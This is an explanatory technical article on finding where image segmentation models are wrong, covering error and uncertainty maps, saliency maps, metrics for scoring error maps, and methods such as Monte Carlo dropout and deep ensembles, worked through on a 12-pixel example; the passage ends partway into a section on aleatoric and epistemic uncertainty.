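# Finding where an image segmentation model is wrong: error maps, uncertainty maps and the limits of saliency maps

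## What a map of segmentation errors is

Image segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In a photograph of a street, the classes might be road, car, rider and sky. A medical scan often has only two classes, foreground (such as a lesion) and background (everything else). The network that assigns the classes is the *segmenter*. For each pixel $i$ of a two-class image, it computes a foreground probability $p_i$ and usually labels the pixel foreground when $p_i$ is at least 0.5. The resulting grid of labels is the *mask*.

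To check a mask, one compares it with a *reference mask*, which a human annotator draws. A pixel that is foreground in both masks is a true positive (TP), and a pixel that is background in both is a true negative (TN). A false positive (FP) is foreground in the mask but background in the reference. A false negative (FN) is the reverse, a piece of the object that the segmenter missed. A common summary is the Dice overlap,

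$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

which is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks with no foreground pixel in common. Its close relative, intersection over union (IoU), is TP divided by TP + FP + FN.

The reference mask is a human judgement, and annotators differ over where a blurred edge runs. *ISLA* (Roca, Daouairi and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that outlines stroke lesions in brain scans, used one radiologist's outline for each of 590 patients. Two radiologists independently outlined 28 of those cases and agreed with each other significantly better than any of the six models tested agreed with the reference. Much of the disagreement between model and reference in that study is therefore probably model error, though some, especially along edges, may come from the annotator.

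### The true error map, on a strip of 12 pixels

The *true error map* marks the pixels where mask and reference mask disagree:

$$e_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the predicted and reference labels of pixel } i \text{ differ,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhang and Chung (2019), in *A Fine-Grain Error Map Prediction and Segmentation Quality Assessment Framework*, gave this definition for heart scans with seven foreground classes. Mistaking one part of the heart for another therefore counts as an error, just as missing a part does. The average of $e_i$ over an image is the share of wrong pixels, and one minus that average is the pixel accuracy.

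Computing $e_i$ requires a reference mask, which a new image doesn't have. A *predicted error map* estimates, without a reference mask, how likely it is that $e_i = 1$ at each pixel.

A strip of 12 pixels can serve as a toy image to illustrate the definitions. It contains two objects, one covering pixels 3–6 and the other pixels 10–11.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
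|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Foreground probability | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mask (threshold 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True error map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

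The mask covers pixels 4–7. Pixels 4–6 are true positives, pixel 7 is a false positive, and pixels 3, 10 and 11 are false negatives. The Dice score is therefore 6/10 = 0.6, and the pixel accuracy is 8/12.

The four errors are of two kinds. At pixels 3 and 7, the segmenter found the object but put its edges one pixel too far to the right. At pixels 10 and 11, it missed an object. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) separates the two kinds by distance from the predicted contour. A wrong pixel within a few pixels of the contour (five, in the main experiments on images 256 pixels wide) is a boundary error, and any other wrong pixel is a non-boundary error. With a band of one pixel on the strip, 3 and 7 are boundary errors and 10 and 11 are not. The band depends only on the predicted mask, so it can be computed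 for new images too.

Most segmentation errors are boundary errors. Zhang and Chung observed that in good masks the wrong regions are thin and lie near class boundaries, while poor masks have larger wrong regions elsewhere. Paul and colleagues' segmenter, a standard convolutional network, mislabelled 3.2% of pixels in photographs of skin lesions, and 21.6% of those wrong pixels were non-boundary errors. In breast ultrasound the figures were 5.6% and 37.9%. However, 40.3% of the skin images and 53.1% of the ultrasound images had at least one non-boundary error. In the ultrasound set, most of these came from lesions that the segmenter missed entirely and from spurious detections in dark regions, which a reviewer who only follows the drawn contour would not find.

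A map of zeros and ones does not by itself distinguish false positives from false negatives. With two classes, however, anyone who has the error map can tell them apart by looking at the mask, because a wrong pixel inside the mask can only be a false positive. This makes the criticism in *SegAssess* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) of maps that only separate right from wrong weaker than it looks. *SegAssess* instead trains a network to sort every pixel of a satellite-image mask into true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. Its better argument for doing so is that the four categories give each other context during training. An earlier system that predicted false positives and false negatives independently sometimes assigned both to the same pixel, although a pixel cannot be both.

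### Three heatmaps that look alike

The last row of the table is an *uncertainty map*, a per-pixel measure of how undecided the segmenter is. The measure here is binary entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which peaks at 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. (There are other measures, such as the disagreement between several networks.) Drawn in colour over the image, an uncertainty map is easy to confuse with a predicted error map, and both are easy to confuse with a *saliency map*, which is a map of how much each input pixel contributed to a chosen output of the model. They correspond to different questions:

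| Map | Question about a pixel |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty map | How undecided is the segmenter about the label here? |
| Predicted error map | How likely is the label here to be wrong? |
| Saliency map | How much did the image content here contribute to the output chosen for explanation? |

On the strip, entropy is highest at pixels 3 and 7, which are both errors. Pixels 10 and 11, the missed object, are *confident errors*, meaning pixels that are wrong but have a predicted probability near 0 or 1. Their entropy is 0.19, the same as that of pixel 5, the object pixel the segmenter got right with most confidence. An alarm threshold low enough to catch the missed object would flag nine of the 12 pixels. *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation* (2021) sets out a general scheme that applies a threshold to the uncertainty map to divide voxels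 (pixels in three dimensions) into certain and uncertain, and also sorts them into right and wrong. Confident errors are in the "misclassified and certain" category.

The first two maps would agree much better if the probabilities were calibrated, so that of all pixels with $p = 0.03$, three in a hundred really were foreground. The chance of error at a pixel would then be the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Entropy rises and falls with that quantity, so it would rank groups of pixels by their risk of error. Calibration fails locally at the missed object, since both pixels with $p = 0.03$ in that stretch are foreground. Even if the probabilities were calibrated, a second network that is also given the image might tell apart two pixels with the same $p$.

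In real scans, uncertainty maps only partly match error maps. *GRC-ProbNet* (2026) compares the two for heart scans using normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. Entropy scored highest, at 0.521, and a map of disagreement between networks scored 0.408. *VIDS-Seg* (2026) shows entropy maps beside error maps for heart ultrasound in children. Its error maps are graded by cross-entropy, which penalises a confident mistake more than an uncertain one. In one illustrative example from an infant, an age group the study treats as outside the training distribution, the entropy of an ensemble (several networks with pooled outputs) was high along the edge of the heart chamber but low in many error-prone regions. The correlation for the ensemble was 0.443, but a single case can't establish how often this mismatch occurs.

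Error and uncertainty maps each have one value per output pixel. A saliency map relates input pixels to a chosen output, so a segmentation has a different saliency map for each output one might explain. The strip has 12 input pixels and 12 foreground scores, which gives 144 possible saliency values. A high value at pixel 5 in the map for pixel 4 would mean that the content of pixel 5 mattered to the score at pixel 4, not that either label is wrong.

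The output being attributed can also be the model's uncertainty. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes attribution of a class score, which traces the pixels that contributed to the classification, from uncertainty attribution, which is used to find the parts of the input that made the prediction uncertain. The result is still a map of causes in the input, and when the model is confident but wrong, there is little uncertainty to attribute.

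### Two senses of "mapping errors to input pixels"

Someone who asks for segmentation errors mapped back to the input may want either of two things.

A map of segmentation errors shows where in the image the model is wrong. The mask and the image share a pixel grid, so an error at output pixel 7 is an error at image pixel 7. Once any resizing is undone, the true error map, or an estimate of it, can be laid directly over the image.

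The other sense is causal, and refers to the pixels whose content led the segmenter to the wrong label. These may lie outside the mislabelled region. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a segmenter labels a cow as a horse. A map of the error's location marks the cow. The paper's saliency method, which looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that must stay in the image to preserve the prediction, instead marked part of the scene around the animal. With the surroundings removed, the segmenter labelled the cow correctly.

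That last step is the most important because it changes the input and observes the output, which gives good evidence that the surroundings mattered to this error in this image. Hoyer and colleagues also interpret the error as a bias from training data in which horses are more likely than cows to appear on roads. That is plausible, but one photograph isn't enough to establish it.

Another of their examples is harder to fit to the causal sense. In a street scene, the segmenter correctly labelled a cyclist's legs as "rider" but labelled the upper body as "person". The bicycle was salient for the legs but not for the upper body. If the explanation is that the segmenter failed to use the bicycle when labelling the upper body, then the error was caused by a missing influence, and a map of contributions would not highlight the bicycle. The missed object on the strip may pose the same problem. We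 can't tell from the table what caused any of its four errors, because it lists only outputs. Finding a cause requires access to the segmenter and some way of altering its input.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Suppose a different segmenter marks pixels 4, 5, 9 and 10 of the strip. It also has three true positives, one false positive and three false negatives, so its Dice is still 0.6, and its accuracy, precision and recall are the same too. But this segmenter found both objects, and each of its errors is a single pixel at an edge. It is therefore much better than the first for counting lesions, although you couldn't tell this from any of the usual metrics.

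One remedy is to sort the errors by kind. *Diagnostics in Semantic Segmentation* did so in 2018, separating misplaced outlines from confused classes and reporting the average uncertainty at each. Bernhard, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *What's Outside the Intersection?*, proposed a finer scheme that puts every wrong pixel into exactly one of three categories, each divided into false positives and false negatives:

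- **Boundary errors** lie close to both true positives and true negatives. The segmenter found the transition between classes but drew it imprecisely.
- **Extent errors** belong to a segment that the model partly found, but lie too far off to count as boundary errors. Half a missing bus would be one.
- **Segment errors** belong to a segment with no overlap at all between mask and reference, such as an object that the model missed or invented.

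Their boundary category is stricter than a band around the predicted contour because pixels must also be close to the reference contour. It therefore cannot be computed for a new image, which has no reference contour. They set the distance limit at 1% of the image diagonal for most datasets and 0.25% for high-resolution street scenes. Dividing each category's pixel count by the number of pixels in the union of the mask and the reference foreground gives three error rates that, together with IoU, add up to 100%.

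| Mask or model | IoU (%) | Boundary (%) | Extent (%) | Segment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip, mask on pixels 4–7 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 0 | 28.6 |
| Strip, mask on pixels 4, 5, 9, 10 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 0 | 0 |
| SETR | 48.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 | 26.6 |
| Mask2Former (ResNet-101) | 48.6 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 34.5 |

The lower two rows show results, averaged over classes, that Bernhard and colleagues report for two older segmenters, SETR and Mask2Former, on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with 150 classes. Their IoU is nearly equal, but Mask2Former produced better outlines and more often got whole segments wrong. Combining the models, with SETR used to identify the classes present in an image and Mask2Former to outline them, raised IoU from 48.6% to 50.1%. With the roles reversed, IoU was 48.0%.

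The boundary errors in the strip rows can be misleading. The second mask has twice the boundary error of the first because it found a second object and so had more edges to get wrong. Bernhard and colleagues correct for this by leaving the more serious errors out of the denominator. This narrows the gap by raising the first mask's boundary rate to 2/5, or 40%, while the second's stays at 57.1%.

Sorting errors by kind doesn't show where they occur. To map their locations, Roca and colleagues warped all 590 brains in the dataset onto a common template, applied the same warps to the false-positive and false-negative maps, and averaged the maps. The value at each point is the share of patients in whom the model was wrong there. They made separate maps for distant errors, those more than 5 mm from any lesion voxel in the other mask.

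Two of the models, PAT and nnU-Net, had similar median Dice scores (0.762 and 0.765), but the maps showed that PAT missed more lesion tissue than nnU-Net in the deep sylvian region, well inside the brain. Both models produced false positives towards the upper back of the brain, which Roca and colleagues traced to uneven scanner brightness. A third model, DAGMNet, produced false positives at the tips of the temporal lobes, often where air next to tissue distorts the signal.

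A false negative can only occur where there is a lesion, and most lesions in this cohort were in the area supplied by the brain's front arteries, so a bright patch there on an averaged map partly reflects where strokes happen. Comparing models on the same patients avoids this problem. Averaging also requires a reference mask for every case and anatomy that is roughly the same from one image to the next, so it doesn't suit street photographs. Every new patient would get the same averaged map, which shows only where the model has tended to fail before.

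## Scoring an error map against the true errors

Uncertainty maps and predicted error maps are specific to one image, unlike the averaged maps of the stroke study. To measure how well such a map locates errors, one computes it for images with reference masks and compares it with the true error map.

The comparison treats the map as a detector of wrong pixels. A "positive" is now a pixel that the segmenter got wrong, whatever its class. The map assigns a value $u_i$ to each pixel $i$ and flags every pixel whose value is above some threshold. Recall is the share of wrong pixels that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are wrong. The scores below differ in how they combine these quantities and in how much credit they give a map for not flagging obvious background.

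### Scores that use only the order of the pixels

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) comes from a plot of recall against the false-positive rate, which here is the share of correct pixels that the map flags. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors that language models make when calling software tools, gives the more intuitive definition: the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. With ties counted as half,

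$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}}).$$

A random error map has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The 12-pixel strip has four wrong and eight correct pixels, which makes 32 pairs of one wrong and one correct pixel. Wrong pixels 3 and 7, at 0.97 bits of entropy, each rank above all eight correct pixels, which gives 16 correctly ordered pairs. Wrong pixels 10 and 11, at 0.19 bits, each rank above only pixels 1, 9 and 12 and tie with pixel 5. With each tie counted as half a pair, they add 7. The AUROC is therefore 23/32 ≈ 0.72.

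The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. Flagging the top two pixels of the strip gives a recall of 0.5 with a precision of 1. Reaching the other two errors means flagging nine pixels in total, which lowers precision to 4/9. The AUPRC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4/9 = 0.72, which happens to equal the AUROC. But the two scales are different, because the AUPRC of a random map equals the share of pixels that are wrong, here 0.33.

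In *Through the Perspective of LiDAR*, a study of laser scans of mangrove forests, Zhang, Chancia and colleagues (2025) gave 0 as the random level of AUPRC. The random level is actually the fraction of pixels that are mislabelled, which was roughly 11–20% for their segmenters, so their uncertainty maps' AUPRC of 0.30–0.40 is perhaps two or three times better than chance. They also found near-perfect precision at low recall, which means that nearly all the flagged pixels were wrong but that they contained few of the errors. This doesn't support their conclusion that a small fraction of uncertain regions captures a large proportion of the errors.

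The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) starts from the other end of the ranking. Sort the $N$ pixels from least to most uncertain, keep the first $k$, and compute the error rate among those:

$$R_k = \frac{e_{(1)} + e_{(2)} + \dots + e_{(k)}}{k},$$

where $e_{(j)}$ is 1 if the $j$-th pixel in the sorted order is wrong and 0 otherwise. The share of pixels kept, $k/N$, is the coverage. AURC is the average of $R_k$ over all $k$ from 1 to $N$, so lower is better. The strip's entropy map has an AURC of 0.19, against 0.33 for a random order. Even a perfect order has 0.08, because keeping the whole image means keeping all its errors. Subtracting the perfect curve gives the area under the sparsification error curve, one of the scores that Ziaee and Ovens (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, describe. On the strip it is 0.12.

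The definition of risk varies between papers. *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as one minus the Dice score of the retained voxels, and computes the area under the risk-coverage curve only between 50% and 90% coverage. This area can't be compared with one based on the error rate.

Recall at a fixed warned area is the natural score for a reviewer with limited time. The most uncertain third of the strip is pixels 2, 3, 6 and 7. They include two of the four errors, so recall and the missed-error fraction are both 0.5. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for finding unexpected objects in street scenes, uses AUPRC as its main pixel score but also reports the false-positive rate at 95% recall. On the strip, reaching 95% recall requires flagging five of the eight correct pixels.

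### Scores that depend on the values in the map

Replacing entropy with the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ would not change any of the scores so far, because it puts the pixels in the same order. Other scores are sensitive to the scale of the map's values.

The uncertainty-error overlap is the Dice overlap between the set $U_\tau$ of pixels whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and the set $E$ of wrong pixels:

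$$\text{UEO}(\tau) = \frac{2\,|U_\tau \cap E|}{|U_\tau| + |E|}.$$

*QCResUNet* (2024) chooses the threshold on validation data from values between 0.05 and 0.95, following a 2020 protocol by Jungo and colleagues. The best thresholds ranged from 0.10 to 0.40 depending on the segmenter, dataset and tissue, so a single fixed threshold would have lowered some maps' scores.

On the strip, flagging only pixels 3 and 7 gives the best overlap, 4/6 = 0.67. Flagging nine pixels, including the missed object, gives 8/13 = 0.62. Tuning the threshold for overlap therefore leaves the missed object unflagged. *QU-BraTS* (2021), a brain-tumour challenge, used a related score. It removed the voxels above a series of uncertainty thresholds, computed Dice on the rest, and penalised the removal of correct voxels.

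Normalised cross-correlation, the score behind *GRC-ProbNet*'s comparison of entropy with errors, is the same as the Pearson correlation when the maps lie directly over each other and one subtracts their means:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)(e_i - \bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2 \sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2}}.$$

The strip's entropy map has a correlation of 0.52 with the true errors. Replacing entropy with the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ raises the correlation to 0.58, even though the pixels stay in the same order. A gap of that size between two published maps may therefore reflect only a difference in scale. The Spearman correlation avoids this problem by comparing ranks instead of values.

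Two further scores, the Brier score and expected calibration error, require actual probabilities. The Brier score is the mean of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is the reference label. It is 0.22 on the strip, and the two pixels of the missed object account for 72% of that. Expected calibration error sorts pixels into bins by confidence, which with two classes is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. It then takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of pixels in each bin. Neither score applies to a map of disagreement between networks, because a disagreement of 0.2 is not a probability of 20%.

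Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A predicted error map with the value 1/3 at every pixel of the strip would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. *SegWithU* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder example in heart scans. Its add-on to a frozen segmenter outputs one map for adjusting probabilities and another for ranking voxels. With only the calibration map, the Brier score barely changed from the full version's (0.0114 against 0.0113), but AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.708. With only the ranking map, AUROC was 0.982 and the Brier score worsened to 0.0122.

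### How easy background inflates the scores

Suppose the strip came from a wider image, with 88 more pixels of plain background. The segmenter gives each of them a foreground probability of 0.01 and gets them all right. The same four errors are just as hard to find as before, but most of the scores change:

| Score of the entropy map | Needs | 12 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | order | 0.72 | 0.98 |
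| AUPRC | order | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| AURC (lower is better) | order | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recall, four pixels warned | order | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall, a third of the image warned | order | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best uncertainty-error overlap | order and a threshold | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | values | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | probabilities | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Calibration error, two bins split at 0.9 (lower is better) | probabilities | 0.23 | 0.02 |

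AUROC rises because pixels 10 and 11 now each outrank 88 more correct pixels. The false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct pixels, so five false alarms give a rate of 5/8 on the short strip and 5/96 on the long one. *On Pixel-level Performance Assessment in Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives a real example of a map that covers a defect along with many defect-free pixels and still has a low false-positive rate.

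Adding easy background pixels doesn't change AUPRC, because neither precision nor recall counts correct pixels that the map leaves unflagged. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, gives this as a reason to prefer precision-recall scores when negatives dominate. If the added pixels had high entropy, AUPRC would rightly fall.

The results of Fu and colleagues show the same effects on real scans:

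| Scans | Method | Dice | AUROC | AURC (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (ACDC) | Test-time augmentation | 0.66 | 0.983 | 8.15 |
| Heart (ACDC) | Deep ensembles | 0.91 | 0.981 | 2.53 |
| Heart (ACDC) | Temperature scaling | 0.90 | 0.971 | 4.68 |
| Heart (ACDC) | SegWithU | 0.90 | 0.984 | 2.49 |
| Brain (BraTS2024) | Deep ensembles | 0.60 | 0.992 | 0.39 |

Test-time augmentation, which averages a segmenter's outputs over altered copies of the scan, produced far worse masks of the heart than deep ensembles. The two methods had nearly equal AUROCs, but their AURCs differed by a factor of three because AURC counts the errors that remain among the retained voxels. Given the similar AUROCs, most of that gap probably comes from the number of errors rather than how well the uncertainty maps rank them.

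AURC can only meaningfully compare methods tested on the same scans. The brain masks in the last row are much worse than the ensemble's heart masks, yet their AURC is less than a sixth as large. This is probably the same dilution as on the long strip, since a tumour takes up little of a brain scan.

### Leaving out the easy pixels and the easy errors

One remedy is to score only a region of interest. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (Brioso, Mondo and colleagues, 2026) computes the Brier score and calibration error only for voxels within 15 mm of the predicted or reference contour. A missed object still counts, because it has a reference contour. But the region depends on the predicted mask, so it differs slightly between segmenters.

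To score how well a map locates errors, they flagged the $b$% most uncertain voxels in each scan, where $b$ is the review budget. They then computed the uncertainty-error overlap and averaged it over budgets from 0 to 5%. A percentile cutoff adapts to the scale of each map, so it needs no tuning. They tested 12 ways of computing entropy with nnU-Net on lymph nodes and spleen in CT scans, using 20 test cases from a cohort of 45 patients at one hospital.

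The best variant's overlap was 0.393 at a budget of 0.5% and only 0.067 at 5%, even though the larger budget caught nearly every error. Errors must therefore make up about 0.17% of the volume, and no map could have scored much higher at the 5% budget. For this reason, the averaged overlaps, 0.152 to 0.173, are worth comparing with each other but not with a perfect score of 1.

With a 1% budget, every variant flagged at least 98.6% of false positives. Averaged over budgets, however, the share of false positives flagged was only 0.06–0.10 higher than the share of true positives flagged. The warned area also included most of the correctly labelled target, so a reviewer would have had to look at nearly all of the target.

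Recall of false negatives is more informative, but tied entropies can distort it. The plain network's map caught 71.8% of false negatives at a 1% budget and 72.9% at 5%. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities, raised these figures to 88.1% and 97.8%. With two classes and one network, scaling shouldn't change the order of the entropies. Rounding probably explains the difference. If many voxels have probabilities so extreme that their computed entropy is exactly zero, the map can't rank them. Brioso and colleagues broke such ties at random, and the plain network's slow gain between 2% and 5% is about what random picks would produce.

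Boundary errors are usually the majority, so they dominate the result even with a budget. On the strip, the four-pixel warning catches both boundary errors and neither of the non-boundary ones, but the overall figure of 0.5 doesn't show this difference. Paul and colleagues therefore compute the missed-error fraction separately for the two kinds, averaging over the images that contain errors of that kind. (An empty mask has no contour, so they count all its pixels as non-boundary.) When they set a single threshold to meet a target for all errors together, it did so but missed on average 31.8% of the non-boundary errors in skin photographs and 36.4% in breast ultrasound.

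Pixel counts also give a large missed lesion more weight than a small one. One can instead count connected groups of wrong pixels, called components. The strip has three: pixel 3, pixel 7, and pixels 10–11. The four-pixel warning touches two of them, for a recall of 0.67. If one ignores single-pixel components, only the missed object at pixels 10–11 is left and recall is 0. The result depends heavily on the minimum size and on how much of a component must lie in the warned area to count as found, so both need stating. With the same single threshold, Paul and colleagues report a recall of 0.722 for false-negative components above a minimum size in the skin photographs and 0.611 in the ultrasound images.

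### Comparing segmenters whose masks differ

Lowering the probability at pixel 6 from 0.90 to 0.45 makes the strip's segmenter worse. It now misses one more object pixel, and Dice falls from 0.60 to 0.44. The new error has an entropy of 0.99 bits, which makes it the easiest error to find. AUROC therefore rises from 0.72 to 0.80, AUPRC from 0.72 to 0.82, and recall with four warned pixels from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the missed object is just as hard to find as before.

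The same problem arises outside segmentation. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that these areas under the curve can't be compared between models, because each model gets different predictions right and wrong and so poses a different detection problem. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method that harms accuracy may raise its AUROC by adding failures that are easy to detect. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that a higher AUPRC can come from better detection or simply from more errors.

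*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* divides AUPRC by the error rate, which corrects for the chance level. On the strip, this ratio also moves in the right direction, falling from 2.2 to 2.0 for the worse segmenter. But its maximum is one over the error rate, so the background problem returns. The original entropy map scores 2.2 on the short strip and 18 on the long one.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it penalises both the errors themselves and a poor ranking of them. On the strip it worsens from 0.19 to 0.22, as it should. AURC suits a choice between complete systems, each with its own segmenter and error map. It is less suitable for judging the error map alone, because a better segmenter can make up for a worse map. Keeping the mask fixed removes this problem. Temperature scaling and SegWithU both leave the segmenter's labels unchanged, so their AURCs on the heart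 scans, 4.68 and 2.49 respectively, differ only because they rank the voxels differently.

### Which scores to report

Ziaee and Ovens advise reporting at least one calibration score, one ranking or detection score, and one spatial or visual assessment. That is a reasonable minimum for a paper on a new method. The choice of ranking score should depend on what the map is for:

1. Whatever the use, fix the region to be scored, and report the share of wrong pixels in it and the Dice score of the mask.
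2. To compare several error maps for one segmenter, report AUPRC on identical masks.
3. To choose between segmenters that each come with their own map, report AURC on identical images.
4. For a map that will guide a reviewer, report recall at the warned area the reviewer has time for. Compute it per image and separately for boundary and non-boundary errors, and add the recall of error components above a stated size.
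5. If the values will serve as probabilities, for instance to estimate how many pixels of a mask are wrong by adding them up, report the Brier score and calibration error of those values within the region.

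## Computing an error map from the segmenter's own uncertainty

If a segmenter outputs probabilities, a single run is enough to compute the entropy of every pixel, which gives a map that one can score in this way. Other methods run the segmenter several times with small changes, or run several segmenters, and measure how much the outputs vary. None of these methods requires a record of the segmenter's past errors.

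### Four ways to produce the map

Softmax entropy is the cheapest. The softmax is the last step in most segmenters, and it turns a pixel's raw scores into class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ that add up to 1. Their entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

which for two classes is the binary entropy used on the strip. It takes one run and almost no extra arithmetic.

*Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) compared entropy maps with the errors of three street-scene segmenters, an older convolutional network (DRN) and two transformers (OneFormer and SegFormer). The three differed in accuracy but mislabelled similar regions, often along the edges of objects. Entropy matched the errors much better than an edge detector run on the photograph did. Most of the edges the detector found had correct labels, and it missed wrong pixels inside objects. However,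 OneFormer had fairly high entropy over most of the image, while the other two had low entropy almost everywhere, so a threshold that suits OneFormer won't suit the others.

Monte Carlo dropout requires a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step. One normally turns dropout off after training, but this method leaves it on and runs the same image through the network $T$ times, each time with a different random part switched off. The average of each pixel's $T$ probabilities gives the mask, and their spread gives the uncertainty. van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, used 50 runs, with dropout after every convolution. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, used 30 runs to segment blood vessels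 in photographs of the retina, with dropout only before the last layer. In one of Maganti's tests, 10 runs ranked errors almost as well as 30 (an AUROC of 0.836 against 0.838).

The position of the dropout layers also affects the amount of computation. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every run, so in Maganti's design only the last layer has to run 30 times.

A deep ensemble consists of $K$ networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Each network segments the image, and the ensemble averages their probabilities. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (Biswas, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained five nnU-Nets to outline cancer lesions in scans that combine anatomy (CT) with the uptake of a radioactive tracer (PET). On the same validation scans, the five networks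 had Dice scores from 61.1% to 64.3%. The ensemble scored 64.0%, better than the average member but worse than the best. *GRC-ProbNet* saved training time by fine-tuning five copies of one pretrained model, but such copies probably share more of their mistakes than separately trained networks do.

Test-time augmentation alters the image instead of the network, segments the altered image, and reverses the alteration on the output so that the pixels line up again. Maganti used the original image, two mirror images, and rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These flips and rotations only move pixels, so one can undo them exactly. A rotation by 10 degrees would need interpolation, which adds small differences of its own.

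| Method | What varies between runs | Extra training | Runs per image in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | nothing | none | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | the part of the network switched off | none, if the network has dropout | 30–50 |
| Deep ensemble | the trained weights | $K-1$ more networks | 5 |
| Test-time augmentation | the orientation of the image | none | 6 |

The number of runs is a better guide to the compute required than published timings. Maganti gives 2.65 seconds per image for 30 dropout runs in one place and 0.82 seconds in another.

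### Being undecided and disagreeing

Suppose $M$ runs give a pixel the probabilities $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, with mean $\bar p$. The entropy of the mean, $H(\bar p)$, is the total uncertainty. It is high if the individual runs are undecided, and also if each run is confident but they contradict one another. Subtracting the average entropy of the runs leaves only the disagreement, which is called the mutual information:

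$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big).$$

The first two rows below show the contrast at its most extreme. The other rows imagine five ensemble members looking at the strip.

| Pixel | Members' foreground probabilities | Total entropy | Mean entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members undecided | all 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Members split | half 0.01, half 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
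| Pixel 3 (edge error) | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Pixel 10 (missed object) | all 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Pixel 10, if one member finds the object | 0.03 four times, 0.95 once | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Total entropy ranks the edge error at pixel 3 above the missed object, even when one member finds that object. Mutual information reverses this order by a wide margin. It is therefore useful for finding objects the members disagree about, but it scores the edge error very low.

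The KL map in *GRC-ProbNet* is mutual information under another name. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between each network's probabilities and the mean:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{c} p_c^{(m)} \log_2 \frac{p_c^{(m)}}{\bar p_c} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big).$$

The two sides are equal because the logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms. Averaged over the networks, one term becomes the entropy of the mean and the other becomes the negative of the mean entropy.

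### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Many papers interpret the mean entropy of the members as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, if a lesion fades into healthy tissue, its edge stays ambiguous however many scans the network trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, so more training data can reduce it.

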